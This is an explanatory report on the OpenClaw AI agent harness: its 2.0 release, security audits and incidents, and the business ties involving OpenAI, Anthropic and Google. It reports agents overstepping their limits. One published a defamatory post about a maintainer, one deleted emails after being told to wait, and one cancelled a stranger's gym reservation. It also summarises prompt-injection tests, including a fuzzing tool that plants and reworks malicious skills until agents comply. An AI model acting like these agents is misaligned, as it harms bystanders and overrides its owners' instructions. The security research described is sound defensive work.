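The project released OpenClaw 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, on 30 August 2026. The release contained over 16,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, which the project estimated was about half of all it had ever merged. The main aim was to make the program easier to install and use.

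Several changes address the winter's failures. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that setup now blocks network installations that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, the cause of the first open gateways. Among other changes, TechSpot reports that users can now enter credentials without exposing them to the model and see where a plugin comes from before installing it. OpenClaw also checks that a script hasn't changed since the user approved the command that runs it. The release notes list many fixes for commands that conceal other commands, the weakness that IBM's testers had exploited in the GitHub assistant.

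Two of the most criticised defaults remained. TechSpot confirmed that sandboxing was still off unless the user turned it on. According to the security notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk and relies on the operating system to keep other users out of the folder.

Encryption would help if someone copied the disk, or if malware took the file without the decryption key. It would help less against a malicious skill, because the agent has to decrypt a credential to use it. Auth0 therefore argues that encryption is the wrong fix and that each skill should receive only the access its task requires. Auth0 sells login management software, so it has a commercial interest in that answer, but ClawHavoc supports the reasoning.

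In version 2.0, an owner can mark a credential as protected, and OpenClaw will then insert it only into requests to approved destinations, without showing it to the model. This protection covers certain encrypted web requests that the gateway makes, but not containers, other machines connected to the agent, or several other kinds of connection. If the owner instead marks a credential as readable by the agent, a command that receives it can print it or send it elsewhere.

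Existing users may also get less protection than they expect, because sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions until someone chooses one of the new modes, which range from read-only to full access. According to the release notes, file protection still has a gap. The program checks that a path is inside an approved folder and then opens it, so an attacker who changes the path between those steps may still reach files outside the folder. The worst flaw Cyera reported in April was a timing error of the same general kind.

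The new sharing feature lets several people work in one agent's session, but the project itself says these controls are not a security boundary, according to Help Net Security. Easier setup is a less obvious risk, because the awkward installation, which Shadow saw as a test of competence, had kept some inexperienced people away. Version 2.0 removed much of that awkwardness without making sandboxing the default.

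The most reassuring evidence about the code came three weeks later, on 21 September, when the project announced the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. According to ClawBeat's summary, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The project says version 2.0 and a parallel long-term release fixed all those that needed action. Several arose because OpenClaw checked a permission at the start of a job but didn't check again when the job changed or the owner withdrew the permission.

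Trail of Bits carried out the audit under a programme it runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme as using OpenAI's models to find bugs in open-source software. OpenAI also employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw. In October, Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits. None of this is a reason to doubt the 24 findings, but an audit by a firm with no ties to OpenAI would have been stronger evidence that the software had few other flaws.

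On 26 September, five days after the announcement, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's Slack component. It was classified as missing authorisation, meaning that the software failed to check whether someone was allowed to do what they asked. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described the program as a major challenge for companies, though very useful.

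One later release loosened a default. When the relevant settings are blank, agents with the right tools can now read and search the conversations of other agents on the same gateway, including those of other users. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn people who run several agents on one gateway to review their settings before upgrading. The project advises users who don't trust each other to run separate gateways.

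## How much of the risk depended on the underlying model

Model developers could not change OpenClaw's default settings or remove malicious skills from ClawHub. Short of cutting customers off, their main way to reduce harm was to train models to refuse dangerous requests more often and follow planted instructions less often. How much this could have reduced harm depends on how much OpenClaw's behavior varies with the model it uses.

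OpenClaw became notorious in February 2026 because agents did things their owners say they never asked for. Nobody has established which model was running in the three best-known cases, so it is unclear from them how much of the risk depended on the model. Two research teams have since tested OpenClaw with named models, which allows a rough comparison.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he said that coding agents had been flooding the project with poor contributions, so the maintainers accepted new code only if a human took part and could show that they understood it.

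In February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the submission responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue" and that Shambaugh closed it. Shambaugh had written up the issue himself to give new programmers practice. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and included invented facts.

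The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific open-source projects, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. When the agent reported comments on its submissions, the operator usually told it to respond without checking with them first. They said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went up. After complaints, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

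The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets its personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent may have added some of the combative lines itself, since OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to rewrite it over time and the operator did not know when those lines had appeared. Shambaugh noted that the file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. If the file is genuine, fairly mild instructions were enough to produce the agent's behavior.

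The model that wrote the post is unknown. The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, they then deleted the machines it ran on, so nobody can check the settings or logs.

It is also uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh found from GitHub records that it published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that ran day and night. A person is therefore unlikely to have typed everything, but the operator could still have given occasional instructions. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. These are estimates by the person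 the post attacked, though he sets out the evidence for each possibility.

In an earlier post, Shambaugh claimed that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it on their websites. He doesn't describe testing this, and one of his readers objected that the operator could have asked for an emotional response to discrimination instead of a hit piece. Even if Shambaugh is right, the agent might have been using one of those companies' models through an API, without the instructions and filters that the company adds on its own site. A refusal on the website would then reflect those additions as well as the model.

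### A dating profile and a deleted inbox

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student and startup founder in California, set up OpenClaw to see what it could do. He told AFP, in a report carried by Taipei Times (2026), that he had told it to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo told AFP he was looking for love, but The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) quotes him complaining that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

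The instruction "other platforms" is broad and arguably covers a dating site for agents. A more cautious model might have asked Luo before describing him to strangers. But AFP's report does not name the model, and Luo is the only source for what he asked the agent to do.

AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, without her consent. She had no AI agent. In The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans*, Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, says a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account in her likeness. If so, a person committed the impersonation and the agent did not exceed its instructions.

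The case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, drew attention because her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

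Reports differ on the damage. TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that it deleted Yue's "entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. All of these reports rely on Yue's statements, and no outsider appears to have examined the inbox or the agent's logs. In all of them, Yue told the agent to wait and it didn't.

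Yue's explanation points to the harness. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness compresses earlier material, a process called context compaction. Yue said her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction. If she is right, even a model that always follows instructions could not have followed this one, because the harness had stopped sending it.

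That may not be the full explanation. Yue also sent repeated commands to stop, and it is unclear from the reports whether these reached the model while it was working. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files, but might have missed something. None of these reports names the model. A model that paused before any bulk deletion might have saved the emails, but an approval step enforced by the harness would have saved them with any model, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

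In a later case, the model is known to be Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In August, Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent running it. The agent had discovered that an Australian gym's booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the person at the top of a waiting list, then told its user, who had been fourth, that they were now third. The evidence is the agent's own message, which could be wrong. If it is accurate, a model from a developer with a published safety framework took away a stranger's place in the queue. Finding out whether another model would have held back would require giving both the same task.

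### A test of 205 attacks on six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, the February paper that Steinberger criticised, used OpenClaw, but an open-ended exercise like that mainly shows what can go wrong in a particular set-up. Measuring how much the model contributes to the risk requires running the same attacks on the same harness with different models.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in April with *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. The team, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the stages of a computer intrusion. The categories run from reconnaissance, such as looking up a machine's network settings, through stealing credentials, moving to other machines and sending data out (exfiltration), to destroying files. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent complied.

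The team ran the cases on OpenClaw and on five products that Chinese companies had built from it. Zhipu AI's AutoClaw and Tencent's QClaw run on the user's computer. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw are mainly cloud services. The team tested OpenClaw once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and once with Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5.

| Agent and, where known, model | Successful attacks, of 205 | Successful attacks without reconnaissance and discovery, of 162 |
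|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 33 (16.1%) | 12 (7.4%) |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (19.5%) | 14 (8.6%) |
| OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | 50 (24.4%) | 24 (14.8%) |
| ArkClaw | 61 (29.8%) | 32 (19.8%) |
| KimiClaw with Kimi-K2.5 | 84 (41.0%) | 50 (30.9%) |
| AutoClaw with GLM-4.6V | 102 (49.8%) | 67 (41.4%) |
| QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55.1%) | 75 (46.3%) |

The percentages come from the paper's case counts. Its own summary table gives slightly lower totals, apparently because it divides by 206.

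The last column leaves out the two categories in which a successful attack is hardest to interpret. Many of their cases ask the agent to list network connections, user accounts or running services. An intruder would want this information, but so might an owner trying to fix a faulty connection. The researchers acknowledge that these requests can be legitimate, but argue that agents should recognise them as a possible first step in an attack. Still, an agent that lists its owner's network settings has not necessarily done anything wrong. These two categories account for 26 of the 40 successful attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini.

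Tencent's QClaw, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had the worst result of the agents tested, complying in 12 of 14 credential cases and 12 of 15 exfiltration cases. Sonnet 4 might have been easy to manipulate, or Tencent's software might have given it too much freedom. The test can't separate these explanations, because the team did not run OpenClaw with Sonnet 4.

### Swapping the model, then the harness

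The three results involving OpenClaw and Kimi-K2.5 allow two comparisons, each of which changes one component.

With OpenClaw as the harness, switching from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi-K2.5 raised the number of successful attacks from 40 to 50:

(50 − 40) / 205 = 4.9 percentage points

With Kimi-K2.5 as the model, switching from OpenClaw to KimiClaw raised it from 50 to 84:

(84 − 50) / 205 = 16.6 percentage points

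On these figures, changing the harness made about 3.4 times as much difference as changing the model. The harness still made more difference when the reconnaissance and discovery cases are excluded, accounting for 16.0 points compared with 6.2 for the model.

Chance could explain the smaller difference. The team collected a little over 1,200 rounds of interaction, roughly one attempt per case for each agent, and a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. If each case is treated as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the model runs from about 3 points lower with Kimi-K2.5 to 13 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for the harness runs from about 8 to 26 points. Because all the agents faced the same 205 cases, comparing them case by case would give more precise estimates, but this cannot be done from the published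 totals.

The results also varied by kind of attack. KimiClaw complied with attempts to make it run malicious code in 6 of 12 cases, while OpenClaw never did. KimiClaw also helped an attacker reach other machines in 8 of 12 cases, compared with 1 for OpenClaw. But KimiClaw protected secrets better. Attackers got data out of OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 in 3 of 15 cases and out of KimiClaw in none. Credential attacks succeeded in 4 of 14 cases against OpenClaw and 2 of 14 against KimiClaw. This may be partly because KimiClaw's web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path to a system's account file, before they reach the agent.

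For credential theft and data exfiltration, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of harness. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 credential requests and all 15 exfiltration requests, while Kimi-K2.5 complied with 4 and 3 of them, respectively. These numbers are small, but stolen keys and private data were among the main losses in the attacks on real OpenClaw users. A developer could therefore have prevented some of the worst harm through training, even if its model made little difference to the overall score.

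The larger effect also reflects more than software design. Moonshot built KimiClaw on OpenClaw and added a web interface, a plugin that links the interface to the agent and an option to run everything in the cloud. The comparison therefore covers whatever Moonshot changed, possibly including the machine and its permissions. Wang and colleagues suggest that KimiClaw uses tools more extensively, takes more steps and has fewer restrictions. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the results and did not test these features separately.

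Moonshot makes both KimiClaw and the model it runs on, Kimi-K2.5. Controlling both gives a company the means to make an agent safer, but KimiClaw let more attacks through overall than the other harness running the same model.

Two models are also too few to represent the market. GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.5 may refuse at fairly similar rates. Comparing a model that had almost no safety training with one that had a great deal could reveal a much larger gap, possibly larger than the one between harnesses.

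The two effects may not be separable anyway. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports that Claude took the initiative in OpenClaw, while OpenAI's Codex kept asking for permission, even to download a model it had been told to run. The article attributes this to OpenClaw having been developed around Claude, with prompts written to suit it. This is one person's impression, but if the explanation is right, a model's caution depends partly on the harness it runs in, and a developer's tests in its own harness could mislead it about how the model behaves in OpenClaw.

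### Attackers who can try again

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks measures how often it resists a first attempt, but real attackers can revise attacks that fail. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes these revisions automatically, to help developers find weaknesses before attackers do.

VeriGrey adapts fuzzing, a standard way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. It plants an instruction in something the agent will read, runs the agent, and records which tools the agent uses and in what order. If a wording leads to a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps that wording and generates variants of it. It also tries to make the planted task look like a necessary part of the user's task, because models tend to ignore instructions that seem irrelevant.

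The researchers ran VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. It was 33% more effective at finding weaknesses than their baseline, a black-box method without this feedback. For OpenClaw, they started with ten malicious skills and had an automated tester converse with the agent, reworking the skills as needed. It found successful versions of all ten skills with Kimi-K2.5 and of nine with Opus 4.6.

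A difference of one skill in ten is very weak evidence of which model is safer. The high success rate with both is more informative. Kimi-K2.5 in OpenClaw resisted about three-quarters of the 205 fixed attacks, but none of the ten skills once VeriGrey could rework them. The two studies used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and Zhang and colleagues counted a skill as successful if any version of it worked. That is a reasonable way to count for a marketplace like ClawHub, though, because an attacker can download OpenClaw, pay for access to the same model, test versions of a skill privately until one works, and upload only that one.

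Better training could still make attackers spend more time and money on each attack, and it would stop some careless attacks. The VeriGrey result suggests that it would not have made OpenClaw safe to run with unvetted skills and full access to the owner's machine. Only the harness maker or the owner could limit that access, which would reduce the damage from an attack that fooled the model.

Neither study measured how often agents harm people in ordinary use. Both used attacks designed by researchers, and neither sampled the models, permissions and tasks of real users. The February incidents were also a different problem, because no attacker is known to have tricked the agents belonging to Luo, Yue or MJ Rathbun's operator. A test for overreach without an attacker would give different models the same vague but honest instructions, such as to join "other platforms", and record which ones stopped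 to ask.

Developers have released newer models since these tests, but no one appears to have published a repeat of either study with them, so there is no public measure of whether they resist attacks inside OpenClaw any better.

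## OpenAI hires the creator and backs a foundation, February 2026

On 14 February 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic's email about the name, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. He also said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. OpenAI did not own OpenClaw, but it now employed the person who decided what the program could do by default.

### Offers from Meta and OpenAI

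Steinberger described the offers on the Lex Fridman Podcast shortly before he settled on one. He said every large venture capital firm had asked for 15 minutes of his time. He didn't want to start a company, partly because he had spent 13 years running one. He also expected a conflict of interest, because a company would sell a version of OpenClaw for workplaces. If a volunteer contributed an audit log, which records what the agent has done, he would be tempted to reserve it for paying customers.

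Steinberger said he was losing $10,000 to $20,000 a month running OpenClaw on his own. He was passing all of its sponsorship money on to the smaller open-source projects it relied on. OpenAI had begun to help with free tokens.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger in push toward autonomous agents* (2026), several major AI companies had courted Steinberger for weeks. He told Fridman that Meta and OpenAI interested him most. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reached him on WhatsApp, asked for ten minutes to finish some coding, and then argued with him about whether Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was the better coding agent. Zuckerberg spent a week using OpenClaw and sent both praise and complaints. Steinberger said he "didn't get the same on the OpenAI side". OpenAI offered computing power, in an amount he could not disclose, and he hinted that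 the offer involved the company's deal with the chipmaker Cerebras.

His condition for either company was that the project stay open source, perhaps on the model of Chrome and Chromium. Google builds the Chrome browser from Chromium, whose code anyone may use, but Google's engineers largely decide how Chromium develops. A similar arrangement would have kept OpenClaw's code open without making the project independent.

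Safety hardly came up in this part of the conversation. Fridman said that both companies knew how to build this kind of technology securely and at scale, and Steinberger replied by describing how much Zuckerberg had played with the program.

### What Steinberger and Altman announced

Steinberger gave safety more attention in his announcement. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes his aim of building an agent "even my mum can use", which he said would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". The remark amounts to an admission that OpenClaw was not yet suitable for people like his mother, but it is about a future product and is not a promise to repair OpenClaw.

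On 15 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". He said a foundation would house OpenClaw as an open-source project that OpenAI would "continue to support". In the same post, quoted in Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*, Altman said he expected the work on personal agents to "quickly become core to our product offerings". OpenAI's later agent product, dots, is part of that work.

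Neither man gave an amount for the sponsorship or a date for the foundation. Steinberger's pay is also unknown. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, guesses that it was "likely a six-figure-plus offer".

The promise of support has the best evidence. In its post launching the foundation, the OpenClaw project credits OpenAI with paying for inference (the computing needed to run models) and providing Codex Security to harden the software. It also names OpenAI as a major donor, without giving an amount.

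The promise about Steinberger's time is harder to check because nobody has published how he divides his hours. He wrote that OpenAI had made strong commitments to let him work on OpenClaw, while SiliconANGLE raised the concern that he would give it less attention. He had told Fridman that his immediate job was to work through a backlog of perhaps 3,000 proposed code changes, but that he had other ideas and would not still be working on OpenClaw at 80. By the time the foundation launched, he was leading Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements shared with the project, and he still made OpenClaw's main decisions.

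TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* reports that Steinberger claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens in one month at OpenAI. The article doesn't break the spending down between OpenClaw and OpenAI's own products.

### What OpenAI acquired

OpenAI hired Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, but did not need to buy the code, because the MIT licence already let anyone copy OpenClaw, change it and sell a product based on it. The licence also meant that OpenAI could not take the existing code away from competitors. Steinberger had considered a more restrictive licence for future versions but thought the change would be very difficult because so many people had contributed.

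Hiring Steinberger gave OpenAI technical expertise and credibility with developers who preferred open tools, according to SiliconANGLE, which OpenClaw's open-source licence could not provide. It also kept him from joining Meta and gave OpenAI an employee with unusual influence over a program that could send customers to any model developer.

OpenAI gained no access to the gateways already running on people's machines and could not change their settings. Users could keep their old version or use the new one with Claude. Steinberger later wrote on X that OpenAI had hired him, "not OpenClaw".

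### The foundation

The foundation took months to set up. Anonymous notes on a 17 April talk, published as *OpenClaw Foundation*, describe it as almost operational but delayed by difficulty opening a US bank account. The notes are weak evidence, though they fit the later timeline. According to the notes, one purpose of the foundation was to prevent the impression that OpenAI had bought OpenClaw.

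In an undated newsletter, *OpenClaw Foundation Starts Hiring*, MyClaw reported that the foundation was operating and hiring, according to board member Dave Morin. The project's formal launch post followed in the summer, before an event it advertised for 11 August. By then the foundation was a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities, which have no shareholders and may not pay out profits to insiders. The post does not give its incorporation date.

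Morin, who founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, was the first board member from outside the project. The foundation started with six engineers and four people in operations. Its largest donor was the University of Michigan, ahead of OpenAI, and the foundation also named Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as major donors. Tencent contributed full-time maintainers for security and for ClawHub, along with a direct channel for sharing vulnerabilities with its own security team. The software company Red Hat assigned a team to the project, and *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) announced its sponsorship on 9 September.

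With this many backers, OpenClaw would be less likely to collapse if OpenAI withdrew its money. Morin and Steinberger want the foundation to be "the Switzerland of AI", where every lab can connect its models and help set standards. But they also wrote that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Because Steinberger works for OpenAI, the foundation could still depend on the company despite having several donors.

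The foundation reportedly has a charter, a technical steering committee and rules on who may release what. These could restrain Steinberger if the committee can overrule him. OpenClaw's launch post mentions an OpenAI commitment to keep the project open and independent, but does not include its terms.

The post also contains little security policy. It describes tools and staff that sponsors had provided, and councils on subjects such as agent identity and evaluations, but does not specify who is responsible when a release turns out to be unsafe. Journalists covering the launch expected a formal security programme, with a published process for reporting flaws, standard severity ratings and defaults that give the agent fewer privileges.

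### ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw

OpenClaw users could log in with a ChatGPT subscription before OpenAI hired Steinberger. The project's manual page *OpenAI* (2026) covered this kind of login by 11 January, according to the revision dates in a copy of the page. OpenAI publicly endorsed the practice later, when Altman told users on X that they could use their subscriptions in OpenClaw and wished them "happy lobstering". Tom's Guide's *I followed Sam Altman's tip and signed into OpenClaw* dates the post to 1 May, while The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* puts it at 2:33am on 2 May, a difference that time zones would explain.

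As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* allowed subscribers to share their plan's usage, including extra credits they had bought, with "eligible partner tools". Sharing was off by default. The page did not name OpenClaw and referred readers elsewhere for the eligibility conditions, so Altman's post remained the clearest statement that OpenClaw qualified.

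OpenAI requires Plus subscribers to separately approve logging in to a tool and letting it use their plan's allowance. The tool gets no extra allowance. Subscribers may not share their passwords or resell access, and the rules for the more expensive Pro plan also prohibit automatic data extraction. None of these conditions requires the agent to run in a sandbox or ask before it deletes files.

The policy made OpenClaw much cheaper to run. Manifest's *ChatGPT Plus*, a software vendor's blog post, estimates that the $20 plan buys $100 to $200 worth of tokens. It also cites OpenAI executive Tibo Sottiaux as saying that two other third-party harnesses, Pi and OpenCode, each accounted for about 5% of Codex traffic. OpenAI was therefore allowing this kind of use well beyond OpenClaw, whose creator it employed.

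The Next Web interpreted the policy as a bet that OpenClaw would bring in enough new subscribers to pay for the computing, the opposite of Anthropic's decision in April to stop covering such use. It put the number of OpenClaw users at 3.2 million. The foundation later claimed 4.5 million new "claws" a week, which must count something other than people, perhaps every agent started. Neither figure shows how many users paid for ChatGPT.

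### OpenAI's software inside the harness

After the hire, OpenClaw announced in its post on OpenAI models that requests to those models would run through OpenAI's Codex software by default. Codex now runs the loop of tool calls and results, while OpenClaw still handles the chat connections, stored memory, scheduled jobs and its own tools.

OpenClaw still works with models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, as promised, but it says OpenAI's models get "the most complete version" of the experience. The project says it is copying good ideas from Codex into the harness that those other models use. One such idea is a search function that lets a model load a tool's description only when it needs the tool. Codex had this function first, while the version for other models was experimental and off by default.

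This set-up also shifts some responsibility to OpenAI. For OpenAI's models, Codex now performs context compaction, the step that Summer Yue blamed for losing her instruction to wait. If the same thing happened to another user, the fault could lie in OpenAI's software. OpenClaw still controls how approvals reach the user, and it still lets the agent work unattended by default.

### Responsibility for OpenClaw's safety

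An employer is not ordinarily liable for software that a programmer gave away before being hired, and the MIT licence disclaims liability for the code. In February, OpenAI could reasonably have said that it had hired Steinberger and was sponsoring someone else's project. That defence weakened as OpenAI endorsed subscription logins and its own software took over part of OpenClaw's work.

OpenAI described itself as a supporter. Neither Altman's posts nor the foundation's account of OpenAI's contribution commits the company to setting minimum safety settings or taking responsibility for harm. The Next Web argues that the foundation gives OpenAI "deniability" while subscriptions give it distribution. It offers no evidence that anyone designed the foundation for that purpose, and Steinberger had his own reasons for wanting one. But it is right that OpenAI's customers were now trusting a program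 with a poor security record with their logins. OpenClaw stores login tokens on the user's disk, and malware had already stolen one user's configuration from there.

On a favourable reading, the hire brought OpenAI someone with rare experience of how strangers attack, misconfigure and misuse a personal agent. TechRadar reports that Steinberger described one approach at the Cloudflare Connect 2026 conference, in which a second agent decides whether to grant the first one permission, and the two negotiate. He says the first agent often drops a risky plan or finds a simpler one within the rules. Codex's automatic review works similarly, and OpenAI does not count those checks against a subscriber's usage limits, which removes one reason to avoid them.

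Steinberger's reputation in February came from building something people wanted, and he had admitted that AI wrote all of its code. Altman praised his ideas about agents working together. SiliconANGLE, which considered the hire a coup, did not mention safety expertise.

The hire can also look like a reward for releasing software with known weaknesses, and another programmer could conclude that it is better to release an agent first and secure it later. By 15 February, researchers had published the one-click takeover and found hundreds of malicious skills. Mijares Torres reported the hire alongside security experts' warnings about the program, and iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI* also reported a warning from China's industry ministry about badly configured copies.

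That inference has limits. Steinberger could also have chosen investors or Meta, so OpenAI alone did not create the reward. The companies wanted him because the program was popular, which it had become despite its flaws. The critics Roytburg describes complained instead that he was selling out an open project to a large company.

OpenAI could have reduced the bad incentive by tying its sponsorship to safer defaults. Neither man announced such a condition, and when version 2.0 came out six months later, new users still had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

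## Anthropic and Google restrict subscription access, January to October 2026

OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers run OpenClaw on their monthly plans. Anthropic and Google sold similar flat-rate plans, but in early 2026 both stopped subscribers from using them with OpenClaw, though Anthropic later partly relented. The dispute was about how users logged in and what they paid. VentureBeat (2026) pointed out in May that Anthropic never cut Claude off from OpenClaw, because anyone with an API key could keep using the two together at metered prices. Google also directed its subscribers to API keys.

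### The January block and the February terms

Anthropic first restricted subscription access on 9 January, before OpenClaw was famous. The tool most affected was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode logged in with a user's Claude subscription and attached labels to its requests that made Anthropic's servers identify them as coming from Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts, which Shihipar called a mistake that the company was reversing.

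Shihipar gave a technical reason, saying that unauthorised harnesses produced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users often blamed Claude when a harness failed. Programmers on the forum Hacker News suspected that the real reason was money. One wrote that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive individual plan cost $200.

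Anthropic added the restriction to its documentation in February, a change that TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reported on the 18th. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts that the new text prohibited using tokens from Free, Pro or Max accounts "in any other product, tool, or service". After programmers protested, Anthropic said that nothing was changing.

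That answer makes some sense if Anthropic saw the text as restating its existing policy. It didn't help users much, because many OpenClaw owners had been logging in with a subscription and apparently still could. TBPN Digest described the February terms as a block, but Anthropic would not have needed to end subscription coverage in April if it had already blocked everyone.

### Google suspends subscribers

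Google enforced its terms more abruptly. In February, it locked people out of Antigravity, its AI coding platform, after they had used their Antigravity logins to supply OpenClaw with tokens from Gemini, Google's model. According to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026), some were paying $250 a month for Google's AI Ultra plan and had no warning. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum, Aminreza_Khoshbahar asked why the company hadn't blocked the connection instead of restricting a paying customer's account.

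Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote on X that Google had seen "a massive increase in malicious usage" that degraded the service for others. He was referring to customers who used the product in a way Google had not intended, not to attackers. PiunikaWeb reports that in many of the blocked accounts, over 90% of the traffic came from outside Antigravity. Mohan conceded that some of these customers had not known they were breaking the terms. He said that Google had "limited capacity" and wanted to be fair to its "actual users". VentureBeat noted at the time that Google had not presented the move as a security measure.

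Google and its customers disagreed about how much the suspensions covered. Mohan said people had lost access only to Antigravity. A reply from Google's support staff, which a subscriber copied into Khoshbahar's thread, indicates that the suspension also covered the command-line program Gemini CLI and other services that used the same private interface. The staff cited a "zero tolerance policy" and refused to restore the account. A few people said they had lost their whole Google account, but the evidence is weaker. PiunikaWeb describes one screenshot of an email from Google that mentions a policy violation without naming OpenClaw.

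On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. A notice in the forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* described a "system-wide automated unban". The prohibition remained, and Google's FAQ now named OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code as tools that subscribers could not use with an Antigravity login. It recommended an API key from one of Google's developer services instead.

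Some of the suspended users had complained that the terms did not mention OpenClaw. Google's additional terms for Antigravity later listed "using OpenClaw with Antigravity OAuth" as an example of a breach that could lead to suspension or termination. In the forum thread *I got banned in AntiGravity*, a reply quoted the same example to Mauricio_Thales, who said he had never linked an outside tool to his Google account. If he was right, Google's filters were also catching people who had followed the rules.

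The terms were unclear in some cases. In *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*, a programmer asked Google whether an outside tool could start Google's own command-line program and let that program handle the login. After Anthropic's next restriction, the company had to answer the same question about OpenClaw.

### The cut-off of 4 April

On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on X that from noon Pacific time the next day, "Claude subscriptions will no longer cover usage on third-party tools like OpenClaw". The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) quotes an email in which Anthropic told customers that the policy applied to all third-party harnesses. The company said it would enforce the policy against OpenClaw first and against others soon after.

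Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to their Claude account, but they now had to pay for each token, which Anthropic called extra usage, or use an API key instead. According to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, to be claimed by 17 April, and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in bundles. It also offered refunds to people who no longer wanted the plan.

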